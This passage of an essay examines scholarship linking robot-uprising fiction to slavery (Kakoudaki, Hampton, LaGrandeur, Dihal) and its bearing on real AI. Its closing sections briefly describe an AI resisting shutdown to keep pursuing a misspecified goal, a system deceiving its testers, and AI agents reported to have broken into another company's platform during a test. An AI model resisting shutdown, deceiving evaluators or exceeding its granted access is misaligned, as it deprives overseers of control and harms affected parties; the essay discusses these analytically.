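The most direct test is *Robota*, Ella Road's adaptation of *R.U.R.*, which the theatre company Headlong staged in Oxford in July 2026. Headlong's *ROBOTA* (2026) describes machines "built to serve, programmed to obey" that begin to dream of freedom when an activist named Helen takes up their cause. Pignatelli's review, *ROBOTA at Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities* (2026), calls them "slave-like", so the comparison with slavery is still easy to see.

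*Robota* drops much of the class politics of Čapek's play. WhatsOnStage's *Headlong's Robota* reports that the communist symbolism has become a debate about the dangers of AI. In an interview with Somerville College (2026), Road said that she made gender a central theme, partly because the play's sexual politics had dated so badly. Pignatelli thought the men's sexual and sometimes violent relations with female robots were among the few parts that felt up to date. These robots have much in common with Kyoko.

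The production also treats the uprising as a story that everyone knows. Its director, Roy Alexander Weise, says in the show's programme, Schwarzman Centre's *ROBOTA*, that the team wanted a version that took account of how many stories *R.U.R.* has inspired. Chitnis, who supplied Road with the literal translation, told the University of Oxford that the new play turns much of the action into a love triangle but still ends in apocalypse, and that its framing scenes include jokes about how these stories always end that way.

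*Robota* is only modest evidence against a decline, because it adapts *R.U.R.*, which already contains an uprising. But Road discarded many of Čapek's characters and rebuilt the middle of the play, and she still told Somerville College that it finishes "somewhere quite similar". The Cold War cannot explain why she kept a similar ending in 2026. Road cites AI as the reason for what she added, and Kakoudaki did not include AI among the causes of the uprising plot in 2014.

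## How well does the argument hold up, and what does it say about real AI?

Kakoudaki was one of several scholars who connected robots with slavery in the 2010s. Gregory Hampton, Kevin LaGrandeur and Kanta Dihal did so using different evidence, and their disagreements with her help show which parts of her argument are stronger.

### Hampton and the American slave narrative

Hampton (1968–2019) taught literature at Howard University, and his *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015) came out a year after Kakoudaki's book. On Eric Molinsky's podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, he explained that he taught the slave narrative, a kind of autobiography by people who had escaped American slavery, as a story in seven moments, and that he found a similar sequence in robot stories. The narrator's birth corresponds to the robot's introduction. Later moments include the robot's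 suffering, the family that brings it into the household, an enlightenment, the wish for freedom, and a plan to escape or sometimes to destroy the master.

His example was the 1999 film of *Bicentennial Man*, with Robin Williams as Andrew. Soon after Andrew arrives, one of the daughters orders him to jump out of a window. The film plays this for laughs, but Hampton found it horrific. The father then tells his family that Andrew is property but that they must treat him as a person. Hampton said that slaveholding households also blurred the line between property and person, denying that slaves were human while depending on their humanity. He linked Andrew's operations and court hearing to a later period, the civil rights era, and asked what an African American would not do to be included. On this reading, the long list of things Andrew must do to qualify as human is part of the allegory, because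 it shows what a society can demand of people it has shut out.

*Jane Eyre* also follows the sequence of birth, hardship, awakening and escape, so the sequence alone proves little. Hampton's comparison is more convincing where a detail is specific to slavery, such as the father's speech about property or the role of reading. Frederick Douglass traced his determination to be free to learning to read, and Asimov's Andrew is attacked on his way to a library.

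Hampton believed that literature directly reflects the people who produce it. He therefore saw European Marxism in *R.U.R.*, as Molinsky reports, and saw *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and Nat Turner's slave rebellion of 1831 in American robot stories. Kakoudaki places robot stories in one long tradition, whereas Hampton divides them into at least two national ones. Hampton's version is easier to check because it implies that a Czech story should lack the American pattern. *R.U.R.* mostly does lack it, since no single Robot tells its story or grows up in a master's household, and the Robots act as a mass. But Domin's talk of buying and selling Robots fits a slave market better than a Marxist account of wage labour.

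### LaGrandeur and the servant out of control

LaGrandeur, who taught at the New York Institute of Technology, looks much further back in *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (2011). He finds artificial servants, and doubts about whether anyone can control them, in ancient Greek, medieval and Renaissance sources. He argues that in each period the maker is glad to extend his own powers but anxious that the servant will displace him.

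LaGrandeur's examples in *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today* (2013) come mostly from the English stage around 1600. In Robert Greene's *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay*, a scholar makes a bronze head that is supposed to build a wall around England and answer hard questions in mathematics and philosophy. Marlowe's Doctor Faustus commands a demon, and Prospero in *The Tempest* commands the spirit Ariel. LaGrandeur says these servants are above all hard to control, so master and slave might change places. He thinks the plays express a fear of independent experimenters, who were gaining influence at the time.

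But Greene's bronze head never rebels. It speaks three times while Bacon sleeps, his human assistant fails to wake him, and a hammer smashes the head. *The Tempest* is closer to Kakoudaki's pattern, because Ariel asks for the liberty Prospero has promised and eventually gets it. But Prospero did not make Ariel, so the play lacks the artificial birth.

LaGrandeur's best evidence for a link with real slavery concerns the homunculus, a small artificial human that alchemists believed they could make. In the earliest recipe he cites in *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents* (2014), the maker mixes human sperm with a phosphorescent stone, places the mixture in the womb of a cow or sheep, and feeds the creature that results on blood. After a year it can tell him about distant events. He may also cut it open alive and rub its fluids on his feet to walk on water.

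The sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus, who left a famous recipe for making an artificial person, ranked such beings below humans because they lacked reason. Partly for the same reason, he grouped American Indians with nymphs, giants and other "wild men". Apologists for enslaving the Indians were then using Aristotle's idea of the natural slave, a being fit to serve because it cannot reason properly. Kakoudaki usually infers the connection between artificial people and slaves from similarities between their stories. LaGrandeur can point to a single writer, Paracelsus, who applied the same standard to artificial people and American Indians.

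LaGrandeur also has evidence against extending Kakoudaki's argument to every period. When a reader asked whether premodern writers worried that an intelligent creation might have to be set free, he answered that there was little sign of it, because most people accepted that some intelligent beings were naturally subservient. Medieval theologians did object to homunculi. William of Auvergne thought it wrong to create animals just to kill them, and Alonso Tostado thought the maker was forcing God to supply a soul, but neither complaint was about the creature's freedom.

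### Dihal and the justice of revolt

Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* (2020) is a chapter in *AI Narratives*, a collection that also includes an essay by LaGrandeur. She starts by observing that people have usually achieved a life of ease by making an exploited underclass do the work. Giving machines muscle power raises no question of exploitation, but giving them minds might. Human slaves were right to rebel, so Dihal asks whether intelligent machines might also be justified in rebelling.

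Kakoudaki compares *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels with the history of slave revolts. In Walton's trilogy, the goddess Athena founds a city modelled on Plato's *Republic*, and Socrates discovers that the machines doing its manual work have minds. The founders also populate the city with children bought at slave markets, so readers can compare human and mechanical servitude in the same place.

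The robot war doesn't closely resemble real slave revolts. In Jamaica in 1831, enslaved workers planned a strike for wages that grew into an uprising. The rebels killed about fourteen white people, and the authorities killed hundreds of rebels. The artificial people in *Blade Runner* are somewhat like these rebels, since they escape from forced labour and want a longer life. But Čapek's Robots kill almost everyone on earth, which is closer to what slaveholders feared than to what most slaves attempted. If the robot uprising preserves a memory of slavery, as Kakoudaki argues, that memory is often the slaveholders'.

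Dihal concludes that uprising stories reflect older accounts of "intelligent people being used as tools" and are not about the technology (quoted in Reviews in History). Kakoudaki could agree with all of this. But Dihal also asks what people would owe a machine that really had a mind, a question Kakoudaki can set aside because she treats artificial people as unreal.

### What reviewers made of the book

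*Anatomy of a Robot* reached historians of technology as well as critics of science fiction, and Hampton reviewed it for *Technology and Culture* in 2016. *Historicizing the Human* (2015), a review by Lisa Swanstrom of Florida Atlantic University for *Science Fiction Studies*, offers the most searching criticism. She calls the chapter on *Frankenstein* fresh and original, which she thinks is hard to do with such a familiar novel. She found especially convincing Kakoudaki's observation that the novel alternately describes Victor and his creature as coming to life and falling lifeless.

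Swanstrom was less happy with the chapter on slavery, in which Kakoudaki reads "The Bicentennial Man" as an allegory of American slavery and then turns to *R.U.R.*, a satire of how workers are treated under capitalism. Swanstrom accepts that the readings are compatible, but objects that Kakoudaki passes over the differences between the two forms of oppression and uses the word "metalfacing" for both. The word alludes to blackface, the make-up white performers wore to mock Black people, but Swanstrom thinks it also erases racial difference. She also finds it strange that the chapter never mentions LaGrandeur's book on artificial slaves, which, like Kakoudaki's, goes back to Aristotle.

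Geoff Willmetts, the reviewer who doubted that Asimov's uncomplaining robots suggest Black labour, complained in SFcrowsnest about the book's long words and was not sure that Kakoudaki had got her message across. *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution*, an essay in the newsletter Everything Is Horrible, compares the robot nursemaid in Asimov's "Robbie" (1940) to the loyal Black "Mammy", a stereotype that *Gone With the Wind* had just made popular again. This comparison answers Willmetts's doubt about Asimov. The Mammy is a servant who never complains, so a contented robot can evoke slavery as easily as a rebellious one.

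### Can one pattern cover two thousand years?

Swanstrom's broader complaint is that Kakoudaki criticises other scholars for ignoring the circumstances in which people wrote their stories, yet is selective about history herself, with no clear reason why some periods get more attention than others. Swanstrom traces the problem to Kakoudaki's structuralist method, which compares the shape of stories across periods. This method shows what Pandora and a film android have in common, but makes it easy to miss what each meant to its first audience.

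Aristotle's remark about shuttles that weave by themselves can be read in two nearly opposite ways. LaGrandeur takes the passage to be about a more convenient kind of slave. In an essay from the Stanford Humanities Center, the passage means that self-moving tools would remove the need for both slaves and hired workers, and that only then could Aristotle imagine an end to the domination that went with Greek slavery. On this second reading, the machine replaces the slave rather than representing one. A critic who already knows *R.U.R.* may find a robot slave in Aristotle because later writers put one there.

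Kakoudaki's best reply is to split her claim in two. The scene in which a made person comes to life is ancient, and she can document it without claiming that its meaning never changed. The plot in which the made person demands rights is much younger, and her own essay *Unmaking People* connects it with the Enlightenment. LaGrandeur's answer to his reader fits this division well, since he found early fears about control but little concern about freedom. But slavery then explains less of the tradition than the sweep of *Anatomy of a Robot* suggests. Pandora, for example, may have very little in common with the robot slave beyond the birth scene.

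### Could anything count against it?

An allegory that can stand for factory workers, suburban wives and enslaved Africans may be able to stand for anyone. According to Kramer's *Robotic History*, Dustin Abnet's history *The American Robot* finds that Americans have pictured the robot in two almost opposite ways, as a human mechanised by industry and as a machine that has become human. If a critic can choose between these meanings for each story, almost any robot will fit the allegory.

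She can answer that workers, wives and slaves in these stories all do necessary work for people who refuse to recognise them fully, and that the robot's body gives those people an excuse. This description excludes some cases, such as a robot that nobody owns or employs and whose standing nobody questions, or a machine that destroys a city because of a faulty sensor.

Comparing robot stories with alien stories would be a stronger test. Aliens also threaten to wipe out humanity, but most have never served anyone. If slavery accounts for the robot plot, then in a sample that no critic picked by hand, sale, punishment, escape and arguments about legal status should appear far more often in robot stories than in alien ones. A similar count across countries could decide between Kakoudaki and Hampton. Kakoudaki and the other scholars here have argued from examples they chose, which can show that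 a pattern exists but not how common it is.

### Fear of real machines

Fiction affects how people react to real robots. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worked at MIT on a robot that consisted of a torso and a head with cameras for eyes. It did not work and was not plugged in, yet visitors told her that it would be unethical to unplug it. By contrast, the journalist Erik Sofge told Molinsky that news coverage of driverless cars contained no talk of an uprising, and he thought this was because nothing about a car looks human. Since a car is far more likely to kill someone than a broken robot is, the two cases suggest that people respond more to a machine's shape than to its danger, as one would expect from Kakoudaki's account of the artificial body.

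DeFalco's *Reading Robots* (2025) adds that engineers often name *Star Wars*, Asimov and Pixar films as inspirations, and that fiction prepares the public to feel curiosity and dread. So Kakoudaki can explain why so many people picture dangerous machines as rebelling servants.

Kakoudaki cannot say whether real AI is dangerous. Fairy tales teach children to fear wolves, but the tales have no bearing on how many wolves live in a forest. Knowing where a fear came from matters only when someone has no other reason for it. A person who expects a robot war because it feels plausible should trust that feeling less after learning how many films have depicted one. Someone who has watched a system deceive its testers has evidence that the history of *R.U.R.* does not weaken. And if the stories are not about technology, as Dihal argues, they give no reason either to fear it or to feel safe about it.

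Critics who explain the fear of AI by its origins can overlook this. In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, Villarreal (2025) sees merit in Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer's *Why We Fear AI: On the Interpretation of Nightmares* (2025), but objects that it relies so heavily on familiar left-wing theory that it rules out a broader discussion of AI.

Many AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry that a capable system could harm people without rebelling. It could pursue a goal that its designers specified badly, or a slightly different goal that it picked up in training. Such a system might resist being switched off because it could not reach its goal once it was off. This could look like a slave's bid for freedom, but the system need not resent anyone or want another life.

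A recent film, *I Am Mother* (2019), tells almost this story. A robot with a gentle voice raises a girl in a bunker, and turns out to be one body of a larger AI that has been killing people to replace them with better ones. Nobody has wronged the AI. As DeFalco describes it, the machine will do anything to achieve its prescribed goal, the survival of the human species. The idea is also old. In a second-century tale by the Greek writer Lucian, a man enchants a pestle to fetch water and does not know how to stop it. When he chops it in two, both halves keep fetching water. Goethe turned the tale into "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". LaGrandeur's emphasis on control fits this tale better than Kakoudaki's emphasis on emancipation does.

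If machines rebelled because people mistreated them, the remedy would be to treat them better or set them free. But freeing a system that has the wrong goal would only give it more room to pursue that goal. The slave who cannot be emancipated is no safeguard either, because a machine that wants nothing for itself and enjoys its work can still do great harm if the work is wrong. Lucian's pestle, for example, causes harm while obeying perfectly.

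When Molinsky said that robots have no consciousness, Hampton replied that defenders of slavery had made a similar argument about slaves. Molinsky objected that robots really aren't human. Hampton then argued that even if robots never become conscious, people who treat a thing like a slave will suffer side effects like those of slaveholding. Bryson, who once titled a paper "Robots Should Be Slaves", came to regret the phrase because people took her to mean that robots could be human and owners could still abuse them. She meant that people build robots and remain responsible for what the robots do. Hampton's second argument does not require robots to have feelings, but it is a prediction about human behaviour, and he offered no evidence for it beyond the analogy with slavery.

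Kakoudaki is not known to have written about either of two matters from 2026, so applying her argument to them goes beyond anything she has said. In the first, AI agents broke into another company's platform during a test. The evaluation group METR investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test scored them. That motive has little to do with freedom, though anyone who knows *R.U.R.* could easily picture an uprising. The second matter is closer to her subject. Anthropic has banned needless cruelty towards its models while remaining highly uncertain whether they have moral status, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that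 AI systems are not conscious. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026), he calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Similarly, Čapek's Robots revolt after a sympathetic reformer has them made more human, and slaveholders blamed abolitionists for stirring up revolts. Kakoudaki's argument helps explain why the dispute sounds familiar, but the resemblance does not prove Suleyman wrong, because slaves were people, while he and Anthropic disagree about whether an AI model has any welfare to protect.
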